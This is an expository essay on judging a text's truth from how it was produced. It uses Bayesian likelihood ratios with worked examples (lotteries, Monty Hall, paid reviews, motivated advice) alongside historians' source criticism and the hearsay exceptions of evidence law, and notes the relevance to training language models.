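# Why a Text Exists as Evidence for Whether It Is True

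## The question and the calculation behind it

A text's production process is everything that led to the text existing and reaching its reader: the author's motive, the genre, the writing and editing, and the selection and distribution. Historians, judges and journalists have long used a document's production process to assess whether its contents are true. The same reasoning is now relevant to language models, the AI systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it, because those collections mix textbooks with sales copy, fiction and propaganda.

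Suppose the sentence "The Grand Hotel is more than a hundred years old" appears in an encyclopedia, in an advertisement for the hotel and in a novel set there. Most readers would believe the encyclopedia, half believe the advertisement and learn almost nothing about the real hotel from the novel. They would be right, because of what each writer would have done if the hotel were new. The encyclopedia's editors would probably have caught the mistake or never made it. The hotel's owner might have printed the sentence anyway, perhaps counting from the founding of an inn that once stood on the site. The novelist wanted an old hotel for the plot and would have written the same words however old the real hotel was.

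A reader who sees the sentence "The hotel is more than a hundred years old" learns that someone wrote it in this kind of text and that the text reached them. Knowing the hotel's age directly would settle the matter, but someone can write the sentence even if it is false. How often that happens depends on the process that produced the text.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has an exact rule for getting from the second statement to the first. It needs two inputs. The prior is the probability of the claim before the reader takes the text into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability that this text would exist if its claim were true, divided by the probability that it would exist if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, is a single multiplication once the prior is in the form of odds:

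odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with C for the claim and T for the existence of the text:

P(C | T) / P(not C | T) = ( P(C) / P(not C) ) × ( P(T | C) / P(T | not C) )

P(C | T) means the probability of C given T. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b), so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%.

Suppose one in four hotels of this kind is more than a hundred years old, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. This figure and the others below are invented to show the arithmetic.

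| Where the sentence appears | Chance of the sentence if the hotel is that old | Chance of the sentence if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 40% | 1% | 40 | 93% |
| Advertisement | 80% | 20% | 4 | 57% |
| Novel | 5% | 5% | 1 | 25% |

On these figures, if the hotel is old, its owner is twice as likely as the encyclopedia's editors to print the sentence. The advertisement is still much weaker evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the chance that the sentence would be printed if it were true to the chance that it would be printed if it were false. The novel has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability that the hotel is old at 25% and gives no reason to think the hotel is new.

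Here, a cue is any feature of a text or its origin that is more common among true texts than among false ones, or the reverse. A feature equally common in both has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of whether a text is true, even if it seems like a sign of reliability.

The multiplication is easy, but estimating the two chances is harder. The second, the chance that the text would exist even if the claim were false, is usually the more difficult to estimate.

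### The lottery report

An early argument about miracles showed the importance of that second chance. The Scottish philosopher David Hume held in "Of Miracles" (1748) that nobody should believe testimony to a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who had Bayes's work published, replied in the 1760s. Earman reprints the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure* and checks it against modern probability theory.

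Price thought that Hume's principle, taken literally, would forbid people to believe the news. Newspapers mostly report uncommon events, such as a man reaching his hundredth year, lightning killing someone, or a woman giving birth to triplets. If a paper is right two times in three and prints nine such stories, six of them are true. But each event is rarer than a false story in the paper, so a follower of Hume would have to reject all nine. The problem is even clearer with lotteries, because any particular result is very improbable beforehand, yet people accept the most ordinary report of it.

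Suppose a lottery like Price's has 10,000 tickets, and a newspaper that names the winner correctly 99% of the time reports that ticket 4,217 has won. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999. If ticket 4,217 did win, the chance of this report is 0.99. If another ticket won, the paper must have made a mistake, which has a chance of 0.01, and the mistake must have landed on 4,217 out of the 9,999 losing numbers. If mistakes fall evenly on the losing tickets, the chance of both is 0.01/9,999. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99 divided by 0.01/9,999, or 989,901. Multiplying by the prior odds gives 99 to 1, so the report is 99% credible. The size of the lottery doesn't affect this result, because adding tickets lowers the chance of this particular mistake in the same proportion as it lowers the odds of this particular win.

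Now suppose the reporter owns ticket 4,217 and every false report names that ticket. The paper is still right 99% of the time, and the chance of the report if the ticket won is still 0.99. But the chance of the report if the ticket lost rises to 0.01, the paper's entire error rate. The likelihood ratio falls to 99, the odds after reading are 99 to 9,999, and the credibility of the report is just under 1%.

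In a million draws, ticket 4,217 wins about 100 times, and the paper correctly reports 99 of those wins. The ticket loses the other 999,900 draws, and the paper makes a mistake in 9,999 of them. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the other tickets, about one of them names 4,217, so there are 99 true reports that it won and about one false one. If all the mistakes name 4,217 because it is the reporter's ticket, there are 99 true reports and 9,999 false ones. The prior, the paper's accuracy and the wording of the report are the same in both cases, and only the way errors arise has changed. Because this reporter never falsely names anyone else's ticket, a report that any other number won is now certain to be true. A figure such as "99% accurate" is an average over all of a newspaper's reports, and may not be the probability that any particular report is true.

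A much weaker bias can still make testimony far less credible. In a chapter of 1814 that Earman also reprints, Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a witness who lies one time in ten and reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers. If the witness has no preference among the false numbers, the report has a 9/10 probability of being true. Laplace then supposed that the witness has bet on 79 and names it in one of every nine lies. The probability drops to 9/120, or 7.5%.

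Price had seen that motive was the weak point. He observed that people would at once believe a report that ticket 1500 came up first in a lottery but would hesitate over ticket 1, though the two results are equally likely. A number that makes a good story gives someone a reason to make it up. He also imagined a group of people who have bet that a certain number will come up first. They would doubt a man who knew of the bet and announced that number, even if he had no stake in it, but would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. The stranger, in Price's words, probably had "nothing but the reality of the fact" to lead him to that number, which is the idea behind a high likelihood ratio.

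Price went too far, however, in claiming that where nobody means to deceive, the improbability of an event never weakens the testimony for it. Laplace's second urn is a counterexample. It holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten reports that the ball drawn was white. The probability that the report is true is 9/1008, which is less than 1%, and Earman shows that the result is the same whether the errors come from lying or from honest misperception. A mistaken witness to the lottery could report any of hundreds of wrong numbers, but a witness who is wrong about a black ball can only report white.

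Hume's instinct holds for the urn but fails for the lottery, so a reader has to decide which of the two a given text resembles. A claim that someone has a very rare disease is like the white ball, because nearly everyone tested is healthy and every false alarm produces that same claim. An incidental detail that nobody had a reason to pick, such as a train leaving at 8.14, is closer to the lottery. Earman thinks miracle reports can resemble either case, depending on what the witness would have seen if there had been no miracle, for instance an empty lake or a man hanging from a balloon by invisible wires.

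Further witnesses can make up for a low prior, because the likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. Each witness at the second urn supplies a ratio of 9 against prior odds of 1 to 999. Three who all report a white ball bring the odds to 729 to 999, still short of even. A fourth brings them to 6,561 to 999, a probability of 87%. The mathematician Charles Babbage made this a general reply to Hume in 1838, arguing that if witnesses are independent and each is more often right than wrong, enough of them can outweigh any improbability. Independence requires that, given the true colour of the ball, one witness's answer carries no further information about another's. If three of the four only repeated the first, they would have done so whether the ball was white or black, so their reports have a ratio of 1 and the four together are no stronger evidence than the first alone. The same is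 true of four websites that copy one press release.

### The rule by which information comes out

The misleading reports discussed so far have all been false, but a true report can also mislead if the reader ignores how someone came to release that truth and not another.

The Monty Hall problem is the best-known case. A contestant on a game show faces three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The contestant picks Door 1. The host opens Door 3, shows a goat, and offers a switch to Door 2. Whether Doors 1 and 2 are now equally likely to hide the car depends on how the host came to open Door 3. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, works through three hosts using Bayes' rule for alternatives that start out equally likely. Under this rule, the probability of each alternative after an event is proportional to how likely the event would be if that alternative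 were true.

| How the host comes to open Door 3 | Chance of this if the car is behind Door 1 | Chance of this if the car is behind Door 2 | Chance of winning by staying | Chance of winning by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He knows where the car is, avoids it, and chooses at random if he has a choice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| He slips and falls against Door 3, which happens to hide a goat | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
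| He knows where the car is, avoids it, and opens the lowest-numbered door he can | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The contestant sees the same open door and the same goat each time. In the first row, which is the standard problem, the host had to open Door 3 if the car was behind Door 2. If the car was behind Door 1, he was equally likely to open Door 2 or Door 3. He is therefore twice as likely to open Door 3 when the car is behind Door 2, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of switching. A host who slips on a banana peel and opens Door 3 by accident is equally likely to do so in either case, so the ratio is 1. The third host is lazy and opens Door 2 whenever he can, so if he walks on to Door 3, the car must be behind Door 2.

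The statistician Glenn Shafer calls such a rule a protocol for new information, meaning a set of rules for what a person will learn and when. He explains the need for one in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* with a puzzle about three prisoners. Art, Bob and Carl know that one of them will die and two will go free, and Art gives each an equal chance of dying. The guard knows who will die but may not tell Art his fate. Art persuades him to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl. If Art now reasons from "Carl will go free", his own chance of dying rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would have risen just as much if the guard had named Bob, so merely asking would have raised Art's chance of dying, which is absurd.

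Shafer's remedy is to reason from "the guard says that Carl will go free". If Bob is condemned, the guard had to name Carl. If Art is condemned, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl. Assuming he was equally likely to name either one in that case, Art's chance of dying stays at 1/3 and Bob's rises to 2/3.

The answer depends heavily on that supposition, and Art may have no evidence for it. If the guard, when free to choose, names Carl with probability q, then Art's chance of dying is q/(1 + q), which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Shafer accepts that someone in this position cannot make a good Bayesian argument for a single number. But he thinks it is often reasonable to proceed without first writing down a complete protocol, as long as nothing suggests a systematic bias in the choice of what to reveal. Where there is such a bias, people who ignore it can be manipulated by whoever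 supplies the information.

*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, shows that the short cut of treating "I was told U" as equivalent to "U is true" is safe exactly when the chance of hearing U is the same in every possible situation in which U is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern prove that it is certain to hold only when the possible messages never overlap, so that in any given situation the informant has exactly one true thing to report. When there are two possible messages and both may be true at once, as with the guard and the game-show host, the condition fails except in degenerate cases. The later paper *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the same explanation of the error. Bayes' rule is sound, but people apply it to a list of possible facts when the list should also include the messages each fact might have produced.

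Authors nearly always have more than one true thing they could write. A company with ten trial results may publish the best one, and the published figure can still be accurate. Readers know that the company chose this result, so to judge whether the drug works, they need some idea of what they would have seen if it did not.

### Historians, ordinary readers and language models

People reasoned in this way long before anyone put numbers to it. In the Donation of Constantine, a Roman emperor supposedly granted the pope authority over the western empire. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed in 1440 that the document was a forgery, partly because its Latin contained words that nobody used in Constantine's day. Historians in nineteenth-century Germany developed this kind of work into a systematic method called source criticism. The historian asks who wrote a document, when and where, how the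 writer could have known what it says, whom the writer wanted to persuade, and through what copies the text has survived. The answers affect the likelihood ratio. An eyewitness was more likely to get a true event right, which raises the top of the fraction, while a writer who stood to gain from the story might have told it even if it were false, which raises the bottom.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which it calls epistemic vigilance, that protect them against misinformation from others. The paper starts from a conflict of interest between listeners and speakers. A listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best to choose whatever message will produce it, true or false. Other people's competence is a smaller worry, since they are on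 average mistaken no more often than the listener is. Communication can survive the conflict because a listener can understand a message without accepting it.

Some psychologists doubt that people are so careful. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read sentences supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept what they read first and examine it afterwards, if at all. Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to the participants whether a sentence about a Monishna was false. When other researchers used sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. This seems a fair reply to the experiment,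 but it also implies that people read uncritically whatever makes no difference to them at the time, which is a good deal of what they read.

On this account trust depends on vigilance. Pedestrians in a crowded street can trust one another not to collide because each is paying some attention to the others. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, defends the stronger view in his title against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who had questioned the basic tenets of the 2010 article. If Sperber is right, a kind of text is reliable partly because its readers check it, and a cue that works well now may stop working if they no longer check.

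Whether language models have anything comparable is a separate question, and it needs to be asked for each way a model can encounter a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This task doesn't directly reward truth, because the model is trained to predict false sentences as well as true ones. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of texts and changes the parameters again. Text that a user places in the prompt reaches the model in context, which affects the current answer but doesn't change the parameters. A model could weigh sources sensibly when it reads them in context and still have absorbed falsehoods from the same sources in training.

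### The genetic fallacy

A standard objection to all of this is that it commits the genetic fallacy, which logic textbooks describe as the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a listener who dismisses a senator's reasons for a proposal because the senator first got the idea from a dream. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives a real case. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, and the tobacco industry was quick to bring this up when Western countries later considered their own bans. German scientists had also been among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and the regime's politics did not change that risk.

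The warning is sound in that whether the cat is on the mat depends only on the cat and the mat, not on the person who believes it. But the history of a belief can still be good evidence about the cat, as Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* If someone with normal eyesight formed the belief by looking at the mat in daylight from a few feet away, it is probably true. One of Klement's examples is close to a reader's situation with a text. He is sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but cannot remember where he learned it. He does not pick up beliefs about Olympic venues at random, so the best explanation for this one is that he read it somewhere reliable, and he may take the existence of the belief as evidence that it is true.

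Klement also finds that a reliable origin supports a claim, but an unreliable one seldom counts against it. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by shaking a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, will still be right half the time. In the odds form, a source that is insensitive to the truth has a likelihood ratio of 1, so learning that a text came from such a source returns the odds to the prior. The odds would fall below the prior only if the text were more likely to exist if its claim were false than if it were true. Klement thinks such sources are rare and gives a possible example, an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about a person's life. But even the astrologer's ratio is probably about 1, since detailed predictions mostly fail because their prior odds were low.

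Returning to the prior can still mean a large drop in confidence. Suppose someone argues that a story must be true because so many people have written it down. That argument depends on an explanation of why they wrote it, and a critic may offer a better one, such as that the writers were copying one another or that their employers wanted the story told. Klement defends this kind of reply as legitimate. It removes the argument's support for the story but leaves open whether the story is true.

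Arguments differ from bare assertions because an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whoever makes it. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* begins with a man who gives a 90% probability to a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist, and 10% to an equally surprising one from a delinquent teenager. He is right to distinguish between them when he has nothing else to go on. The title refers to cases where the reader also has the reasons. Once the reader has checked every step, the author's identity adds little, because it was mainly useful as a clue to whether the steps were good.

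The history of the Monty Hall problem supports this. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer in 1990, thousands of readers wrote to her, including many professional mathematicians who insisted she was wrong. A reader who judged by credentials alone would have sided with the mathematicians. Vos Savant asked school classes across the United States to try the game with pennies and paper cups, and according to Rosenthal, they reported that she was right.

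Few texts can be checked in full like that. A reader of a paper on a new drug can redo the division that turns 30 recoveries among 200 patients into 15%, but has to trust the people who counted the patients and the recoveries.

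## Identifying the genre and the author's motive

A reader who cannot check a text's claims directly can start by identifying its genre and which of its statements the author or publisher vouches for. Genre conventions are the expectations that writers and readers share about which statements are vouched for. They matter because someone who vouches for a statement usually has something to lose if it is false, and so is less likely to publish a false statement than a writer who does not vouch for it.

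An encyclopedia's editors vouch for nearly every sentence in an entry, including the dates and the spelling of names, while news writers vouch for less. If a newspaper reports that a minister called a bridge safe, it vouches only for the minister having said so. The reader still has only the minister's word about the bridge. American courts draw the same line when they apply the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside the current trial if a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true. The drafters' notes in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) mention a dispute in which customers' letters of complaint were used to explain why General Motors had cancelled a dealer's franchise. The letters were not hearsay, because they could have been the company's reason even if every complaint was unfair.

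Advertisers vouch for the price, size and ingredients because buyers can ask for a refund if these are wrong. A café that claims to serve the best coffee in town doesn't run that risk. Satirists expect readers to know that the events they describe never happened, but the joke often depends on something true. A satirical report that a railway company will replace its trains with apologies is some evidence that the trains run late, but no evidence that the company has such a plan.

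Novelists don't claim that their characters are real, but they may take great care to get the setting right. While James Joyce was finishing *Ulysses* in Paris, he wrote to his aunt in Dublin to ask whether an ordinary person could climb over the railings at 7 Eccles Street and drop down unhurt. In the novel, Leopold Bloom lives there and gets in this way after finding that he has left his key behind. If Joyce's aunt had said that nobody could do it, he would presumably have changed the scene, so the scene is evidence that the climb was possible. It is not evidence that Bloom existed, because Joyce would have written about him whether or not he was real.

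A bookkeeper vouches for the date and amount of each entry in a business ledger, but perhaps not for the description. The line "consulting, $5,000" is strong evidence that $5,000 left the account and weaker evidence that anybody did any consulting. As with the novel, a reader needs a separate likelihood ratio for each statement, because a single ratio for the whole text would be too high for some statements and too low for others.

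### Witnesses in spite of themselves

The statements that an author most wants readers to believe are often not the most useful ones. The French medievalist Marc Bloch, in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, estimated that at least three quarters of the saints' lives from the early Middle Ages contain nothing solid about the saints. But he considered them invaluable evidence of how people lived and thought at the time of writing, which their authors had no wish to describe. He took the same view of the duc de Saint-Simon's memoirs, which are often wrong about events in Louis XIV's reign but reveal a great deal about how a nobleman at that court thought.

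Bloch separated historical documents whose authors meant to inform the public or posterity from those whose authors did not. Herodotus wrote his history so that people would not forget great deeds, whereas the Egyptians who put guides to the afterlife in tombs expected only the dead to recite them and only the gods to hear. Bloch called writers like these Egyptians *témoins malgré eux*, witnesses in spite of themselves, and thought historians had learned to rely on them more and more. Writing in 1942, he asked who would not rather have a few secret diplomatic papers or confidential reports from military commanders than all the newspapers of 1938 or 1939.

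Incidental remarks are useful evidence because authors seldom gain anything by lying in them. Suppose a medieval merchant's letter about an order of cloth mentions that the bridge at the north gate has collapsed. If he gains nothing from the claim, he is far more likely to write it when the bridge is down than when it is standing. But if the cloth is late and he is blaming the bridge, he might well have written the same words with the bridge intact.

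Bloch admits that these documents can also be false. He gives the example of a papal bull that freed a monastery from its bishop's authority, which the monks kept in a chest to show to any bishop who interfered. They weren't thinking of historians, but they badly wanted the bishop to believe it, and Bloch notes that many bulls were forged. He replies that any distortion in such documents was at least not aimed at posterity. But a forgery good enough to fool a bishop may also fool a historian. The important question is whether the author wanted the intended reader to believe the particular statement. A forger who invented the exemption would still have tried to copy the usual form of a papal document, so even a forged bull can be good evidence of what papal documents looked like.

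Another weakness of incidental remarks is that authors may not bother to check them. The merchant had no reason to lie about the bridge, but he may have been repeating gossip.

People give more weight to information that nobody meant to pass on, although in one experiment the difference was small. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the design, which they took from Watson and Morgan, in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*. Two players saw pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more there were of one colour than the other. One player had easier pictures with the same answers. The player with the harder pictures made a guess, then saw either a number the other had sent as advice or the other's actual answer, as if by spying, and could revise the guess. The payoffs ranged from fully shared to winner-takes-all. On average, people moved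 about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards a spied answer. Wu and colleagues found the same preference in two language models.

### What payment does to praise

A reader can include an author's motive when calculating the odds that a claim is true, like any other evidence. In a made-up example, an unpaid reviewer praises 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones, while a paid reviewer praises everything. A reader who thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad then finds a review that praises it. The review should raise the reader's estimate that the product is good from 50% to 80% if the reviewer was unpaid, but should not change it if the reviewer was paid.

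| Who wrote the review | Chance of praise if the product is good | Chance of praise if it is bad | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unpaid reviewer | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| A paid reviewer | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Someone with an even chance of being paid | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |

The ratio in the last row is 1.5, which comes from averaging the chances of praise first and then dividing 90% by 60%. Averaging the ratios 4 and 1 would give 2.5, which is wrong. The correct ratio is much closer to the paid reviewer's because paid reviewers write most of the praise for bad products. If 100 people review a bad product and 50 of them are paid, all 50 praise it and so do 10 of the others. Even if only one reviewer in ten is paid, the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.9.

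A hostile review is equally strong evidence that a product is bad whatever share of reviewers is paid. Paid reviewers never write one, so its writer must be unpaid, and unpaid reviewers are four times as likely to criticise a bad product as a good one.

More praise helps only if the reviewers' payments are independent. If each of four reviewers independently has an even chance of being paid, their ratios multiply to about 5.1, slightly better than a single review known to be unpaid. Suppose instead that the manufacturer has paid either all four or none, with equal probability. The chance that all four praise a good product is half of 1 plus half of 0.8⁴, or about 70.5%. For a bad product it is half of 1 plus half of 0.2⁴, or about 50.1%. The ratio is 1.4, so four favourable reviews are weaker evidence than one. Four honest reviewers would often disagree even about a good product, so unanimous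 praise makes it more likely that they were paid.

### A model of motivated advice

People who are paid to recommend something rarely do nothing but praise it. A friend who gets a $10 bonus for recommending a credit card may still mention that the card is terrible. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) proposed a model that covers such mixed motives in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) describes the model in full and tests it on people.

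The model has a speaker who recommends something and a listener who decides what to make of the recommendation. It begins with what the speaker wants:

R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here a is an action the listener might take, such as signing up for a card. If the listener takes it, R_L(a) is the listener's reward and R_S(a) is the speaker's. The speaker's benevolence is λ (lambda), which ranges from 0, where the speaker cares only about their own reward, to 1, where they care only about the listener's. R_joint(a) is therefore how much the speaker wants the listener to take action a.

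The speaker then chooses what to say:

P_S(u) ∝ exp( β_S × Σ R_joint(a) × π_L0(a | u) )

P_S(u) is the probability that the speaker makes the statement u. π_L0(a | u) is the probability that L0, a naive listener who takes advice at face value, would do a after hearing u. The speaker multiplies this probability by R_joint(a) for every available action and adds up the results, as the sign Σ indicates, to get the expected value of making the statement. The function exp raises e, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets, so better statements become more likely. β_S measures how reliably the speaker picks the best statement, and at β_S = 0 the speaker picks at random. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the values for all possible statements still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

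Finally, a vigilant listener, L1, reasons backwards from the statement to the reward:

P_L1(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

A is the set of available actions. The left side is the probability the listener now assigns to each possible value of their own reward. The first term on the right is the chance that a speaker with these rewards and this benevolence would have said u, and the other three are the listener's priors. This is Bayes' rule again, with the likelihood derived from a theory of the speaker. A listener who is unsure of the speaker's bonus or benevolence sums over all the possibilities, just as the reader of reviews averaged over paid and unpaid authors.

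In an invented example, one of two cards, A and B, is better for the listener, who gains 1 from the better card and 0 from the other. The listener thinks each card is equally likely to be the better one. The speaker knows which is better, expects the listener to follow any recommendation, and has β_S = 4. Card A may carry a referral bonus worth 1 to the speaker. In this case, the speaker is a fairly selfish stranger (λ = 0.2) who is offered the bonus. If B is the better card, recommending A is worth 0.8 to the stranger and recommending B is worth 0.2. The difference of 0.6, multiplied by 4, gives 2.4, so the chance that the stranger recommends A is 1/(1 + e^−2.4), or 92%. If A is the better card, the difference is 1 and the chance is 98%.

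| Speaker who recommends card A | Chance of this if A is better | Chance of this if B is better | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.2), no bonus | 69% | 31% | 2.2 | 69% |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2), bonus on A | 98% | 92% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Friend (λ = 0.8), no bonus | 96% | 4% | 25 | 96% |
| Friend (λ = 0.8), bonus on A | 98% | 8% | 12 | 92% |

The bonus removes nearly all the value of the stranger's advice but only about four percentage points from the friend's. Statisticians call this effect explaining away: the bonus is a sufficient reason for the stranger to recommend card A, so the card's quality is no longer needed to explain the recommendation.

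The 2025 paper tested these predictions on 626 American adults, who read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, whose bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how far they agreed that the card was much better for them than other cards. Larger bonuses made the advice less convincing, but less so when participants thought the adviser was more benevolent. Across the 16 combinations in each story, the correlation between the model's average predictions and participants' average answers was between 0.94 and 0.99.

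Those correlations do not show that people reason as the model does, because a simple rule that subtracts the speaker's reward from the speaker's benevolence explained just as much of the variation, about 32% for each. A second experiment, with 555 people, separated the model from the rule. This time the adviser and the person who signed up split the bonus equally, and the other stories also tied the adviser's gain to the listener's. The model uses a number ρ (rho) to measure how closely the two rewards go together. When ρ is positive, the chance that the option is good for the listener, before any recommendation, becomes (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ × x, where x is the speaker's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, that chance is 75% if the speaker gets the top bonus and 25% if the speaker gets none.

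People now trusted the advice more when the bonus was larger. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.96 in all three stories, while the subtraction rule's correlations were negative. Flipping the rule's sign would have fixed this, but the rule would then have failed in the first experiment. However, the researchers explained beforehand that the rewards went together, and they excluded 83 people who had not understood this. They also stated every bonus openly, which writers often don't do. The experiments show that people can use information about incentives sensibly once they have it, but give little evidence of how often people notice a hidden incentive.

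An author's stake in a claim is therefore a reason to doubt it only if the author would gain from being believed even if the claim were false. If a mountain guide says that a rope will hold and is tied to the same rope, the guide's stake is a reason to believe the claim. The model also leaves out competence, because it assumes that the speaker knows what is good for the listener. Its equations would give a high ratio to a devoted friend who knows nothing about credit cards, though the friend deserves a much lower one.

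### Statements that cost their author something

People sometimes write statements that would harm them if believed, and they also keep routine records that they need to be accurate. Lawyers have thought about both kinds of evidence for centuries, and both are exceptions to the rule against hearsay. Courts prefer witnesses who testify in person, under oath and under cross-examination, and an out-of-court statement usually lacks all three safeguards. The exceptions cover situations that supposedly make up for the missing safeguards.

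Under *Rule 803* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can admit a business record if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event, and if the business regularly kept such records. The drafters' notes in the United States Code attribute the reliability of these records to systematic checking, habits of precision, the duty to be accurate and the business's own reliance on them. According to vLex's *§ 33.10 Business Records*, the underlying assumption is that businesses keep accurate records out of self-interest, since few can survive for long without them.

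This protection covers only people doing their regular job. A police officer may copy down a bystander's words correctly, but the bystander had no job-related duty to report anything. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York court kept out such a report. As with the newspaper and the minister, the officer's care makes it probable that the bystander said those words, but doesn't make them more likely to be true.

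Courts had more trouble with motive. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway's trustees wanted to use a report that their own train driver, who had since died, had made about a collision at a level crossing. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the report was for use in litigation and not in running trains. The court below had called the driver's statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent." Judge Clark objected in dissent that hardly any grocer's account book would pass such a test, and he had a point, because a grocer gains by writing down that a customer owes money. The drafters decided that no formula would settle every case, so they made routine records admissible in general but let judges exclude them if the circumstances suggested they were untrustworthy. The opposing side must now show that a record is untrustworthy.

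The grocer has a financial motive not to record that a customer has paid, because the entry gives up his claim to the money. This makes the entry a statement against interest, which courts can admit if the person who made it is unavailable to testify. The rule's drafters reasoned that people do not make statements that damage themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. The prospect of harm makes such statements less likely whether they are true or false, but it should deter false ones far more. Suppose a manufacturer's engineer would say the company's battery was dangerous in 10% of cases where it was, and in 0.1% of cases where it was not. The admission would be rare, but its likelihood ratio would be 100.

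When a statement goes against its author's interest, that is a reason to believe that statement, but not the ones around it. In the English case *Higham v. Ridgway* (1808), a court accepted a dead man-midwife's note of the day he had delivered a child because he had marked the bill as paid. The word "paid" was against his interest, but the date was not. The date may well have been right, but the reason to believe it is that he was keeping a routine record.

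The mistake is more dangerous if the author has something to gain from the other statements, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson, and that a Cuban had given them to him with instructions to leave them in a certain dumpster. When the agent began to arrange a delivery there, Harris admitted that he had made up the Cuban and the dumpster, but still said he was carrying the drugs for Williamson. Harris then refused to testify, and the trial judge let the agent repeat Harris's statements to the jury, which convicted Williamson.

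The Supreme Court set that judgment aside. Justice O'Connor observed that a lie works very well when mixed with truth, and that damaging admissions are especially persuasive. On her reading, judges must examine a confession remark by remark and admit only those that are themselves against the speaker's interest. Harris gave up his only possible defence by saying that he knew about the cocaine, but he lost very little by naming Williamson, and he might have hoped for a lighter sentence as a minor offender who helped to catch a major one. Justice Kennedy and two others would have admitted more of the surrounding narrative. Justice Ginsburg and three others would have admitted none of the confession, since police had caught Harris with the drugs and a denial would hardly have helped him.

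Justice Ginsburg's argument applies outside the courtroom too. An admission is strong evidence of honesty only if the author could have gained by keeping quiet. A hotel that admits in its advertisement that the rooms are small loses little, because guests will notice as soon as they arrive. The admission may also lead readers to believe the next sentence, about the hotel's age.

Courts also worry that someone might invent a confession to clear a friend, so in criminal cases they require corroboration for a statement that exposes the person who made it to criminal liability. The federal rules committee approved a change to this requirement in 2024, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch. The committee explained in its note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* that some courts had looked only at the circumstances of a confession and refused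 to consider independent evidence. Judges must now also consider independent evidence, such as anything that places the person who confessed near the crime.

The hearsay exceptions are a useful list of reasons to trust a document, but they rest on lawyers' assumptions about how people behave, and the drafters report the criticism that the system fails to separate good hearsay from bad. The exceptions also determine only what a jury may hear, and the jury still has to decide whether to believe it.

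### The criterion of embarrassment

The drafters of the American rules also wanted to admit statements that would expose their maker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace, since they thought shame as strong a motive as money, but the enacted rule leaves this out. Historians of early Christianity, however, have relied heavily on shame as a sign of truth. Much of their evidence about Jesus comes from the gospels, whose authors wanted to spread the faith. The criterion of embarrassment picks out stories that, in the words of the scholar John P. Meier, "would have embarrassed or created difficulty for the early Church." Bible Odyssey's *Criterion of Embarrassment* explains that Christians would not have invented stories that embarrassed them, so such stories are probably true.

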